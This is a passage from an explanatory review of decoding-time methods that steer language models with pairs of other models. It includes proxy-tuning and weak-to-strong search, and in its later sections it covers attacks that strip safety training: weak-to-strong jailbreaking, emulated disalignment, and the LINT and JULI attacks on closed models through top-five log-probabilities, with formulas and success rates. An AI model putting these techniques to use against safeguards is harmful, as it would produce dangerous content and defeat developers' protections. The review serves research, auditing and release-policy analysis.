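Three years later, in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) applied the formula to general instruction-following training and called this proxy-tuning. (Earlier work on emulated fine-tuning used the same calculation mainly to study what training at different scales contributes.) They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and its chat version as the small pair to steer the 13- and 70-billion-parameter base models.

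| Test | 70B base | 7B chat | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Grade-school maths, accuracy | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Toxic responses | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Misleading questions, true and informative answers | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3% | 55.9% | 59.2% | 68.3% |

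Liu, Han and colleagues calculate that proxy-tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap between the base and chat models at 70B, and 91% at 13B, but results varied widely by task. By the scores in the table, it closed about half of the gap in maths and scored higher than the chat model on open-ended misleading questions. The comparison with the base model is also generous, because the 7B chat model achieves most of these gains by itself. The proxy-tuned 70B model scored 5.5 points higher than the 7B chat model on open-ended instructions and 9 points higher in maths.

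On misleading questions, the proxy-tuned 70B model gave true answers 92.3% of the time, against 85.8% for the chat model. It scored only one point lower on informativeness, so it was not simply declining to answer. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage some of its knowledge, which steering leaves intact.

Their token-level measurements support the idea that the small pair mostly contributes style and reasoning. In maths answers, steering changed the probabilities more on the left side of equations, where the model sets up a calculation, than on the right side, where it states the result. On the misleading questions, the words steering promoted most included "Here", "Additionally" and "While". But the formula can also introduce patterns that the large model would almost never produce alone. When the small model had learned to put four hash symbols before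 each final answer, the steered models did so more than 99.7% of the time.

The large model does not always help. For programming, Liu, Han and colleagues used a 7B model with extensive further training on code. Proxy-tuning raised the 13B base model's score on one benchmark from 33.7% to 65.7%, but the 7B code model scored 68.9% on its own. They suggest that a larger model's general training adds little once the small model has specialized. By contrast, *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) uses a small model trained to reason at length to guide a much larger one without that training, because training the large model would take a lot of compute.

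Liu, Han and colleagues also tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, whose weights OpenAI had not released. The interface returned only five log-probabilities and could not continue a partly written answer, so they could steer only a single token. They used multiple-choice questions about recent news, where only the tokens A, B, C and D mattered. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, although the tuned small model scored only 37.2% alone. The gain is statistically significant, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers had trained the small model on news articles retrieved for the test questions themselves. The experiment shows that a few log-probabilities can be enough to steer one token usefully, but it does not show that five are enough to steer a whole answer.

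### Models with different vocabularies

The formula multiplies probabilities token by token, so all three models must use the same vocabulary. If one model treats "refusal" as a single token and another splits it into "ref" and "usal", there is no matching probability to multiply. The small models therefore usually come from the same family as the large one, since developers often release a family in several sizes with one vocabulary. Anyone who downloads such a family has both the large model and a small one to fine-tune.

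*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement. Its method, ByteSampler, converts a model's probabilities for the next token into probabilities for the next byte, a unit of stored text equal to one letter in ordinary English. In the simplest case, the probability that the next letter is "c" is the sum of the probabilities of all tokens that begin with "c". The method also accounts for tokens that would start within the existing text and extend past its end. Once every model predicts bytes, the formula applies as before.

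Hayase and colleagues used a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to steer the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, which has a different vocabulary. On grade-school maths, the base model scored 55.3% and the tuned small model 51.9%, but the combination scored 76.6%. On a broad test of academic knowledge, the combination scored 59.5%, compared with 27.8% for the base model and 35.2% for the tuned small model. Their method, ByteSampler, generates text byte by byte, which is slower, and it supports most but not all vocabularies. Still, a developer can no longer assume that an unusual vocabulary prevents outsiders from steering its model with someone else's small models.

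### Weak-to-strong search

Another way around the vocabulary problem is to leave the large model's token probabilities unchanged and choose among passages it writes. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a blockwise search in which the two small models score the candidate passages. The small models receive each passage as text and split it into their own tokens.

The score is the logarithm of the tuned model's probability for the text divided by the untuned model's. Rearranging the formula for P*, the best distribution under a reward and a KL penalty, shows why this is a sensible choice:

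r(y) = β · log( P*(y) / P₀(y) ) + β · log Z

If training turned the untuned model P₀ into P*, the log-ratio of P* to P₀ gives the reward behind that training, apart from a scale and a constant that is the same for every answer. The log-ratio can also score unfinished answers, which ordinary reward models score badly, because it is a sum over tokens and can be totaled at any point. Zhou and colleagues show that, for an ideally trained model, this running total tracks the expected reward of the finished answer.

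Zhou and colleagues tested the search on 805 varied instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the opponent and the judge. Guidance from a 7B pair raised the 70B Llama 3 chat model's win rate from 34.4% to 37.9%, although the tuned small model alone won only about 10% of the time. The gain is modest, but it shows that a weaker model can help select better text from a stronger one. In a simpler test, writing positive film reviews, adjusting individual tokens worked better than searching, provided the strength of the adjustment was well chosen. They think that changing a word such as "hate" to "love" was often enough. Search did better on summaries, where whole passages matter.

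The method also works on a model that returns only text, as long as the service lets the caller continue a partly written answer. With GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the win rate rose from 16.0% to 20.1%. The researchers used longer passages in this test because the service reprocessed all the earlier text at every call, which made frequent choices expensive.

This version needs much less access than the formula but is less powerful. It can only select from what the large model writes unaided, so it would do little against a model that refuses in nearly every sample. The formula can make even such a model likely to comply.

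### Turning the formula against safety training

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, used a pair of small models to transfer the effect of harmful training to a much larger safety-trained model. An attacker fine-tunes a small safety-trained model to answer harmful requests and keeps the original version as the untuned model. The ratio between the two models' next-token probabilities then steers the larger model.

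The idea came from comparing the 7B Llama 2 chat model with a harmful copy. Zhao and colleagues had the copy write answers and measured how far the two models' probabilities diverged at each token. On harmful questions, the divergence was greatest at the start and shrank as the answer went on. The overlap between the two models' ten most likely tokens grew from about 50% to more than 60%. Qi and colleagues called the same pattern shallow alignment.

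The 13B chat model differed more from the harmful 7B copy than the 7B chat model did. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as greater resistance in the stronger model. However, models of different sizes would differ somewhat even with identical safety training, so the comparison is weak evidence of greater resistance.

Shallow alignment explains why a small guide might be enough. The two small models' predictions differ strongly at the start of an answer, where the ratio pushes the large model towards compliance. As their predictions converge, the ratio approaches 1 and the large model's own predictions increasingly determine the answer. Zhao and colleagues compare this to an automated form of prefilling, with the small models supplying an opening suited to each request.

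They attacked five open models. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests.

| Model | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B chat | 1.3% | 99.4% |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 0.2% | 99.2% |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 67.7% | 99.2% |
| Vicuna 13B | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| InternLM 20B | 92.1% | 100.0% |

The two Llama 2 results are the most informative because the other three models already answered most of the requests without the attack. Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals, so an evasive or useless answer could count as a success. On two broader sets of harmful requests, the attack succeeded against the Llama 2 models 96% to 97% of the time. It also worked in Chinese and French.

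The headline rate depends on using a guide fine-tuned to answer harmful requests. Such a guide with only 1.3 billion parameters still achieved 74.0% against the 70B model. With an ordinary base model as the guide, which the attacker would not need to fine-tune, the rate fell to 39.8% against the 13B model and 35.7% against the 70B model, probably because a base model lacks safety training but has not learned to comply either.

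Anyone who can produce such a guide might also be able to fine-tune the large model directly. When Zhao and colleagues compared the two approaches at 13B, direct fine-tuning reached 93.7% on AdvBench and steering reached 99.4%. The attack's main advantage is that it saves computation, because the attacker never has to train the large model. Running two 7B models alongside a 70B model adds only about 20% to the computation of running the 70B model alone.

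### Whether the large model supplies the content

If the harmful content came from the guide, an attacker could use the guide alone. The attack adds risk only if the large model supplies knowledge or abilities that the guide lacks.

Zhao and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that it does. When GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5, the steered 70B model averaged 4.07 and the harmful 7B guide averaged 3.47. This is consistent with the larger model making the answers more capable. However, the steering has a setting that amplifies the difference between the small models, and raising it increased harm scores by itself. Harm ratings also don't measure whether the instructions in an answer would work.

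The other evidence comes from comparing the wording of the steered models' answers with that of the guide's. BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.16 and 0.21. Zhao and colleagues point out that translation researchers usually treat scores above 0.3 as reasonably similar, and conclude that the large models were not copying the guide. But the differently worded answers had much the same meaning, scoring 0.79 to 0.87 on a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1.

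Neither number is enough to determine where the content came from, because two answers to the same question will be similar in meaning whoever writes them, and two samples from the same model can differ a good deal in wording. A useful baseline would be the similarity between two answers from the guide, or between the guide's answer and one from a large model fine-tuned directly. Without a baseline, the scores rule out little besides word-for-word copying.

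Maths gives a cleaner test because answers are either right or wrong. In *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, Lu, Guo and Kong (2026) used a 70B Llama 3.1 model that other researchers had trained to refuse maths questions. The guide was an ordinary 8B model from the same family, and its counterpart was an 8B model trained to refuse maths. The table shows the share of problems solved at three levels of difficulty, with refusals counted as failures.

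| Difficulty | 8B guide alone | 70B without refusal training | Steering only the start of the answer | Steering the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 61% | 70% | 69–72% | 73% |
| Level 3 | 37% | 52% | 46–51% | 56% |
| Level 5 | 10% | 22% | 11–15% | 26% |

The fourth column is weak-to-strong jailbreaking at three strengths, and the last is the formula with α at 1 throughout. At levels 1 and 3, both methods solved clearly more problems than the guide, so much of the ability must have come from the large model. On the hardest problems, steering only the start did little better than the guide, while steering throughout matched the original 70B model. With 300 problems per level, the difference between 22% and 26% could easily be due to chance. Steering only the start also produced a final answer less often, which accounts for part of its lower score.

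These results are good evidence that steering can recover abilities a large model already has, but they don't show that every large model has dangerous abilities to recover. The 70B model had learned maths before researchers trained it to refuse, whereas a developer may have kept some dangerous material out of a model's training data. The proxy-tuning result on code also suggests that when the small model guiding it is the specialist, the large model may contribute nothing or even make the answer worse.

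### A retest with much weaker results

In *JULI*, Wang, Hu and Wagner (2025) compared their own new attack with older ones, including weak-to-strong jailbreaking. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer to an AdvBench request from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| Model | Without the attack | With weak-to-strong jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 1.21 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.40 | 2.38 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.04 | 1.64 |
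| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 3.04 | 3.82 |

On the 8B Llama 3 model, the average answer was only a little worse than a general or cautious response, scoring 1.26 on a stricter 0-to-5 scale that Wang and colleagues designed to reward useful detail. The attack had no effect on a version of the model with circuit breakers, a defence built into the weights.

Better safety training in newer models cannot fully explain the gap, because the attack was also weak on Llama 2, the family on which it had originally succeeded 99% of the time. The different measure of success explains some of it. An answer can avoid every refusal phrase and still be vague, so an attack can have a success rate near 100% and a low average score. But Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate answers on a 5-point scale, and their steered Llama 2 models averaged about 4. The two sets of ratings are not directly comparable, but a change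 of judge seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The guide is a more likely explanation. Wang and colleagues used a 1B guide for the Llama 3 8B model. The original experiments mostly used 7B guides, and the success rate dropped to 74% with a 1.3B one. A small guide may spread its probability over more ways to begin a harmful answer, which would bring the ratios closer to 1. The strength of the steering and the quality of the guide's fine-tuning could matter too. Wang and colleagues ran the older attacks with the default settings in those attacks' published code, and researchers introducing a new attack have less reason to tune the ones they compare it with.

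A decisive test would change one of these factors at a time, for example by rating the original 7B guide's results on the newer scale. Until someone does this, the retest is best taken as evidence that the attack's success depends on how it is carried out, so not every attacker who tries it should expect a 99% success rate.

### The proposed defence

Zhao and colleagues also tried to protect the 13B Llama 2 chat model by training it further to make a set of harmful answers less likely. They say in their introduction that this defence reduced the attack success rate by 20%. In their results section, they report a decrease of 20% to 40% for a different kind of attack, which searches for decoding settings that make a model comply, but only 5% to 10% for weak-to-strong jailbreaking.

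That leaves a success rate of roughly 90%, down from about 99%, so the defence did not stop the attack. It did little harm to the model's ordinary abilities, with accuracy on grade-school maths falling by less than one percentage point.

### Tests on newer models

Nearly all the models in the original experiments date from 2023. Lu and colleagues tested the attack on two later models, Llama 3.3 70B from 2024 and gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. They used 200 harmful requests from each of two benchmarks. They then used an automated classifier to check whether the answers provided what was requested, which is a stricter test than looking for refusal phrases.

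Weak-to-strong jailbreaking succeeded less than 30% of the time on gpt-oss-120b, even with a 20-billion-parameter guide. Applying the formula to the whole answer with α = 1 also succeeded less than 30% of the time. OpenAI had trained this model to reason about its safety rules before answering, which may be why steering it towards compliance was less effective. Noise in the ratio may also be a reason. If one small model gives a token a probability of 0.000001 and the other gives it 0.00001, the ratio is 10, even though the token is extremely unlikely under both.

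Lu and colleagues then used a modified rule that is less sensitive to such noise, and the success rate on gpt-oss-120b rose to that of the guide alone. The original formula's low rate was therefore not reliable evidence that the model could resist this kind of attack. An attacker would gain from adding the larger model only if its answers were more useful than the guide's, which a success rate does not measure.

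The paper also explains mathematically when the original formula should work. It makes two assumptions. The guide's probabilities must be accurate about what an unrestricted model would write, and the small safety-trained model must correctly predict, on average, what the large one will do. Under these assumptions, steering raises the average log-probability of the unrestricted model's tokens by at least

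D(P_guide ‖ P_small safe)

The guaranteed improvement is the KL divergence between the two small models. No other way of combining the three models' probabilities can guarantee a larger improvement by this measure. With shallow alignment, the two small models differ most at the start of an answer, so the guaranteed improvement is also largest there. The poor result on gpt-oss-120b suggests that the assumptions do not hold well for that model, or that closer agreement with an unrestricted model's probabilities is not enough to produce a harmful answer.

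Lu and colleagues note that a defender could use the same mathematics to steer an unsafe model towards a safer one, but they consider jailbreaking the easiest application because it tolerates errors in the small models' predictions. An attacker needs only one successful attempt, while a provider that relies on steering for safety needs it to work on nearly every request.

Training that changes more than the opening of an answer, as the method in *SAVeR²* does, would weaken the original reason to expect a brief push to be enough. The formula might still work, because it can steer every token. If an attacker fine-tunes a small model that has had the same deeper training, the ratio may stay far from 1 for longer.

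## Reversing alignment by contrasting a model with its own base version

Emulated disalignment, an attack from 2024, requires no training, unlike weak-to-strong jailbreaking, which requires someone to fine-tune a small model to answer harmful requests. The attack uses an aligned model and its base model, which developers often publish together, and steers the base model away from what the aligned model would write. It most strongly promotes the harmful answers that safety training has suppressed most.

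### The reward implied by a pair of models

The attack builds on emulated fine-tuning, which Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. Like weak-to-strong search, emulated fine-tuning treats the log-ratio of a tuned model's probabilities to its base model's as the reward that the tuning optimized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) had already used this relationship to train models on human preferences without reinforcement learning.

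Mitchell and colleagues point out that the link holds for any fine-tuned model, however its developer trained it. With β at 1, define the reward as

r(y) = log( P_tuned(y) / P_base(y) )

Then P_base(y) · exp(r(y)) equals P_tuned(y), so the tuned model is the best possible one for this reward. The reward records what training changed, even if the developer never wrote it down, and anyone with both models can calculate it and apply it to a third model.

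One example is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A small base model gives high probability to his birth year as well as to two cities. The small tuned model has learned to answer with a place, but it can't identify the correct city. A large base model encodes the facts but might answer with the year. Steering the large model with the small pair, as in proxy-tuning, removes the year and leaves the correct city as the most likely answer.

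In tests on three model families, steering a large base model with a pair of small models, one tuned and one base, closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large tuned models. Steering a small base model with a large pair mostly improved helpfulness. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that knowledge comes mainly from pretraining and helpfulness from fine-tuning. GPT-4 judged both qualities, and it agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained a factual error. The researchers checked 30 of the disagreements and found GPT-4 right in 77% of them.

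They also fine-tuned one 7B model only for helpfulness and another only for harmlessness, then mixed the two log-ratios. Changing the mix moved the output smoothly between the two aims without retraining. Someone who can set the harmlessness weight to zero can also make it negative.

### Deriving the attack

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), several of whom also worked on weak-to-strong search, took that step in *Emulated Disalignment*. They treat the log-ratio of an aligned model's probabilities to its base model's as a safety reward. They first checked that this works by comparing safe and harmful answers to the same harmful queries. The log-ratio tended to be higher for the safe answers in all four model families they tested.

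They then look for the distribution that makes this reward as low as possible while staying close to the base model. This is the objective from reward-guided decoding with −α · r in place of the reward, where α sets the strength of the reversal. The solution is

P(y) = P_base(y) · exp( −α · log[ P_aligned(y) / P_base(y) ] ) / Z

which simplifies to

P(y) = P_base(y)^(α+1) / ( P_aligned(y)^α · Z )

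Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer to a harmful request with probability 0.40 and a harmless one with probability 0.60, while the aligned model's probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95. With α = 1, the harmful answer gets a value of 0.40² / 0.05 = 3.2 and the harmless one 0.60² / 0.95 = 0.38. Dividing by their sum, 3.58, gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.89. If further safety training had reduced the aligned model's 0.05 to 0.01, the two values would be 16 and 0.36, and the harmful answer's probability would be 0.98.

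| Harmful answer, aligned model | Harmful answer, contrast at α = 0.5 | Harmful answer, contrast at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (no safety training) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The base model's probability is 0.40 in every row. In this sense, an attacker can use stronger alignment to cause greater harm. The aligned model generates none of the harmful text, but its probabilities show which answers safety training suppressed and by how much.

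### From whole answers to tokens

The derivation is exact for whole answers, but a decoder picks one token at a time. Zhou and colleagues, like Mitchell and colleagues before them, therefore apply the formula to next-token probabilities and rescale them to add up to one at every step. This gives a different distribution from the exact one. *Power-SMC* (2026) and *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) explain why for a related method, which raises a model's probabilities to a power. The exact version rescales once, over complete answers, so a token's probability depends on everything that could follow it, which the token-level version doesn't take into account.

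For example, suppose an answer can open in two ways, and both models give each opening a probability of 0.5. After the first opening, the models give harmful answers probabilities of 0.40 and 0.05, as in the example above. After the second, both always continue harmlessly. The token-level formula leaves each opening at 50%, because both models assign them the same probabilities. The exact formula multiplies the first by 3.58 and the second by 1, which raises the first to 78% after normalization. The overall chance of a harmful answer is then 70%, compared with 45% under the token-level formula.

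Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation has only a "loosely bounded regret", meaning a loose limit on how far it can fall short of the best result. They cite a theorem from *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018), in which Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues combined separately trained robot skills, such as stacking Lego blocks and avoiding an obstacle, by averaging the values each had learned for possible actions. Haarnoja and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse the combination could be than the best policy for both tasks, but described it as "likely quite loose". The limit gets weaker as the actions that the two skills call for become more different.

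The theorem covers averaging, so even this guarantee may not apply to emulated disalignment, which subtracts one model's log-probabilities from the other's. If a similar limit did apply, it would be weakest for strongly aligned models, because they differ most from their base models. Judging by the derivation, these are also the models an attacker could exploit most.

Like weak-to-strong jailbreaking, the formula is sensitive to noise in small probabilities. Suppose a stray symbol has a probability of 0.001 under the base model and 0.000001 under the aligned one. With α at 1, its score is 0.001² / 0.000001 = 1, which gives it a probability of about 22% when it competes with the two options in the first example. With α at 2, that probability rises to about 97%. Zhou and colleagues saw this kind of breakdown in practice. As they raised α, the share of harmful answers rose and then fell, and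 the text became repetitive and eventually meaningless. They compare this to reward over-optimization.

### What the experiments measured

Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on four pairs of 7B models, from the Llama 1, Llama 2, Mistral and Alpaca families. They took 200 harmless and 200 harmful queries from each of three datasets. They used two automated classifiers, OpenAI's moderation tool and Meta's Llama Guard, to assess whether the answers were harmful. This gives 48 combinations of family, dataset, query type and classifier.

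The attack instructs the base model to be malicious and leaves the aligned model with its usual instruction. The researchers compared it with three simpler methods. One gave the malicious instruction to the base model alone, another gave it to the aligned model alone, and the third contrasted the base model under a malicious instruction with the same model under a benign one. The table shows the average share of answers that the classifiers judged harmful.

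| Family | Aligned model alone | Base model alone | Base model contrasted with itself | Emulated disalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 5.5% | 19.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama 2 | 2.1% | 21.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral | 11.1% | 15.3% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 9.0% | 27.4% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

Emulated disalignment had the highest rate in 43 of the 48 combinations. The five exceptions all involved harmful queries judged by OpenAI's tool, which evaluates the answer without the question.

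Averaged over the four families, the attack raised the harmful rate from 21% for the base model alone to 38%, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a doubling. Contrasting the base model with itself raises the rate to 30%, so about half of the increase does not depend on the aligned model.

The averages also combine harmful and harmless queries. The rate rose from 33% to 47% for harmful queries and from 9% to 30% for harmless ones, so most of the overall increase came from harmless queries. In one published example, a question about why people eat turkey at Thanksgiving produced a hateful rant, the kind of answer that would be no use to an attacker seeking help with a crime. Zhou and colleagues explain that the malicious instruction tends to produce a few harmful words early on, and the model then continues in the same way.

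### Whether stronger alignment backfires

The main evidence that safer models are easier to make harmful comes from a controlled experiment. Zhou and colleagues trained seven aligned versions of one base model, pushing each towards safe answers with a different strength. They also trained seven versions directly towards harmful answers, the result that emulated disalignment approximates. A reward model scored the safety of answers to harmful queries.

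Over most of the range, the safer the aligned model was, the less safe the output of emulated disalignment became. The attack even produced less safe answers than direct training towards harm. With the most strongly aligned models, however, it was much less effective than direct training, and raising α widened the gap. At the highest strength, the answers tended to be too brief to do much harm. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the token-level approximation is the cause. They also found that the attack generally needs a smaller α against strongly aligned models, so the poor results at larger values do not show that such models are safe from it.

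Mixed pairs of published models give some further support. The Llama 1, Llama 2 and Alpaca families share a vocabulary, so the researchers could pair any base model with any aligned one. By the harmful rates in the table, Llama 2's aligned model was the hardest to corrupt with a malicious instruction, followed by Llama 1's and then Alpaca's. Steering the Llama 2 base model away from these aligned models produced harmful rates of 42.2%, 41.3% and 31.8% respectively. The same order held for the Llama 1 base model but not for the Alpaca one. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there are only three aligned models and they also differ in other ways.

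*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a related pattern in models fine-tuned on insecure code. Models with stronger initial alignment lost more of it, with a correlation of −0.60. This is evidence about changing a model's weights rather than steering its decoding. Models that start out better aligned also have more alignment to lose, which may partly explain the correlation.

### What the contrast adds to a base model

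Anyone who can carry out emulated disalignment already has the base model, which has had no safety training. The attack's marginal risk therefore depends on how much more harmful its output is than what the attacker could get from the base model alone.

Zhou and colleagues' own results suggest that the difference may be small. When they put five examples of harmful questions and answers in the base model's prompt, its rate of harmful responses rose to about the level of emulated disalignment without examples. Combining the two raised the rate further. Replacing the aligned model with a base model prompted with five safe examples worked much less well. A few examples therefore cannot easily replace the aligned model, but an attacker may not need it.

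In *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave base models a few example dialogues and then 240 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for relevance, clarity, factuality, depth and detail. The 70B Llama 2 base model scored 4.22 for relevance and 3.30 for detail, while the chat version fine-tuned on harmful data scored 3.14 and 2.28. By these ratings, prompting the base model was at least as effective as fine-tuning the chat model.

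The five separate scores are more informative than their average, which Wang and colleagues use as a measure of risk. One method designed to make base models behave safely scored only 1.22 for relevance on the 70B model, which means its answers were mostly refusals or off topic. Its average was still 3.29, above the 3.13 for the base model without examples, because such answers can be clear and accurate.

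Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether answers were accurate or detailed, and their classifiers can flag text that would be useless to an attacker. In one of their published examples, the dataset labels a query about abandoned buildings as harmful. The three simpler methods produced inoffensive descriptions of such buildings. The steered model's answer soon drifted into claims about race and sexual violence, and both classifiers flagged it.

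Answers like this are expected because alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions and stay on the subject. The log-ratio does not separate these skills from safety, so reversing it pushes the model away from all of them. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking avoids much of this problem by using a guide that has learned to comply. The problem should also be smaller when the two models differ mainly in safety training. The Alpaca pair comes closest to this because its "base" model had already learned to follow instructions, and the attack produced its highest rates of harmful answers on that pair.

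The measured increase matters for insults and hateful propaganda because their wording is the harm. Technical misuse, however, requires correct and complete instructions. The contrast can make a base model more likely to use information it learned in training, but it adds no new information, and these experiments do not show that the resulting answers are more useful than the base model's own.

### Using the contrast to find faults

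Developers and auditors use nearly the same calculation to find out what training did to a model. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, the decoder exaggerates the difference between a model before and after training, which makes rare side effects common enough to notice. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. It gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about once in 10,000 attempts, and amplification raised this to about once in 30. The investigations in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* also use the technique, under the name logit diff amplification.

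Goodfire cautions that amplification reveals a behaviour without measuring how often it normally occurs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates that frequency. It applies the emulated disalignment formula to a model before and after safety fine-tuning, measures how often the amplified model fails, and uses the result to calculate the failure rate without amplification. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With up to about 1,000 labelled answers, the method could estimate failure rates as low as 1 in 100,000, while direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of labelled answers at such rates.

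Contrasting two models can also make outputs safer. In *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026), Hu and colleagues tested contrastive decoding that steers a protein-design model away from a copy of itself fine-tuned on toxic proteins.

### Publishing both versions

Zhou and colleagues argue that releasing a strong base model together with its aligned version creates a risk the developer did not intend. They say this challenges the claim, which they quote from Meta's Llama 2 paper, that open release "when done safely, will be a net benefit to society". They call for reassessing open access even to aligned models.

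The attack needs both models' full next-token distributions, so it mainly concerns models with open weights. The risk of releasing the second model depends on which one is already public. If the base model is public, releasing the aligned version makes the contrast possible, but a few examples in a prompt can raise the rate of harmful responses by about as much. Withholding the aligned version would also leave ordinary users with only the less safe model. There is more reason for caution when only the aligned model is public, because releasing the base model gives attackers a model that hasn't been trained to refuse. But attackers could already remove much of the aligned model's safety training by fine-tuning it, as Qi and colleagues did with 100 examples.

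Withholding either the base model or the aligned model may not prevent the attack. As the mixed pairs show, an attacker can use another developer's aligned model if the vocabularies match. Others may also make a substitute for a missing base model. Less than two weeks after OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, VentureBeat reported that the researcher Jack Morris had published a version of the smaller one that behaves more like a base model and is less aligned. Such a substitute may or may not work in emulated disalignment, but an attacker could use it directly.

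Base models also have legitimate uses that aligned models cannot fully replace. Wang and colleagues find base models easy to misuse but argue that they should remain open, because researchers need them to develop better alignment methods and companies can adapt them without paying to train a model from scratch. Wang and colleagues want safeguards against misuse that preserve this access. They describe what the safeguards should achieve but don't propose one. Publishing both the base and aligned versions also lets outside auditors use methods such as ALE, which need the model's full probabilities before and after training.

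These benefits do not determine whether a particular base model is safe to publish. The experiments on emulated disalignment used models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, all from 2023 or earlier. For a far more capable model, the decision to publish should depend mainly on what the base model can do by itself, since an attacker can use it without combining it with an aligned model.

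## Steering a commercial model through five log-probabilities per token

Weak-to-strong jailbreaking and emulated disalignment need a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but commercial services that return log-probabilities usually give them for only a few tokens. *JULI* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), which also retested weak-to-strong jailbreaking, tested whether five tokens per position are enough. A small trained component reweighted the returned tokens to favour harmful answers, and the model continued from the token the attacker's decoder chose. The attack needed no weights, base model or guide model.

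The attack targeted two closed Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It drew much more harmful information from Pro than a text-only attack did, but only a little more from Flash.

### An earlier attack with longer lists

*Make Them Spill the Beans! Coercive Knowledge Extraction from (Production) LLMs* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used a refusing model's less likely tokens to reach harmful answers. Its method, LINT, makes the model continue from a lower-ranked token at a few points in its answer. With the 1,000 most likely tokens available, LINT succeeded on the first attempt for an average of 92% of 50 harmful questions across five open models. At least two of the researchers checked each answer for relevance, completeness and clarity.

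Most of the tokens that LINT chose ranked among the top 500. Wang and colleagues therefore say that LINT needs 500 tokens, which rules it out on commercial services. Zhang and colleagues' own results are more mixed. They also tried LINT with only five tokens, with and without a fixed phrase of agreement at the start of the answer.

| Model | Success with five tokens | Success with five tokens and a fixed opening |
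|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 8% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 76% | 76% |
| text-davinci-003 | 46% | 92% |

Limiting the attacker to five tokens per step stopped most attacks on Llama 2 but not on GPT-3.5. Attacks succeeded less often on text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, than on GPT-3.5, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the older model had learned less about harmful topics. But the success rate on text-davinci-003 rose to 92% with a fixed opening, which suggests that the model had learned enough and that the five tokens often included none that could start a harmful answer.

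On Llama 2 70B, LINT took an average of 229 seconds per successful answer, compared with 2,111 for GCG, the attack that adds a computer-generated string to the request. JULI is faster still. On a local copy of Llama 3 8B, Wang and colleagues measured 99.7 seconds for LINT and 0.71 for JULI, their own attack.

### What the five tokens contain

Wang and colleagues took 100 harmful requests with reference answers and checked how often the answers' tokens were among a model's most likely choices. For several models, more than 85% of the tokens were in the top five. They conclude that these top-five lists leak the model's knowledge of harmful answers.

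The measurement does not fully support that conclusion. At each position, the model was continuing a harmful answer that it had not started. Much of any text is also easy to predict, and the study gives no comparable figure for harmless answers or for a model that lacks the relevant knowledge. The tokens outside the top five may also matter most. If all five choices at the start of an answer lead to a refusal, it matters little that later tokens would have been on the list.

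### Results on Gemini

Wang and colleagues had GPT models grade the answers to AdvBench requests on the same two scales as in their retest of weak-to-strong jailbreaking. The harm score measures compliance from 1 to 5, and the stricter information score measures useful detail from 0 to 5.

| Method | Pro, harm score | Pro, information score | Flash, harm score | Flash, information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
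| No attack | 1.02 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Fixed opening | 1.91 | 1.21 | 2.09 | 1.29 |
| FLIP | 2.52 | 1.38 | 3.13 | 1.33 |
| JULI with five tokens | 4.19 | 3.19 | 2.52 | 1.74 |

FLIP is the only attack in the table that works through text alone. It disguises the request so that the model has to decode it. The fixed-opening attack requires prefilling.

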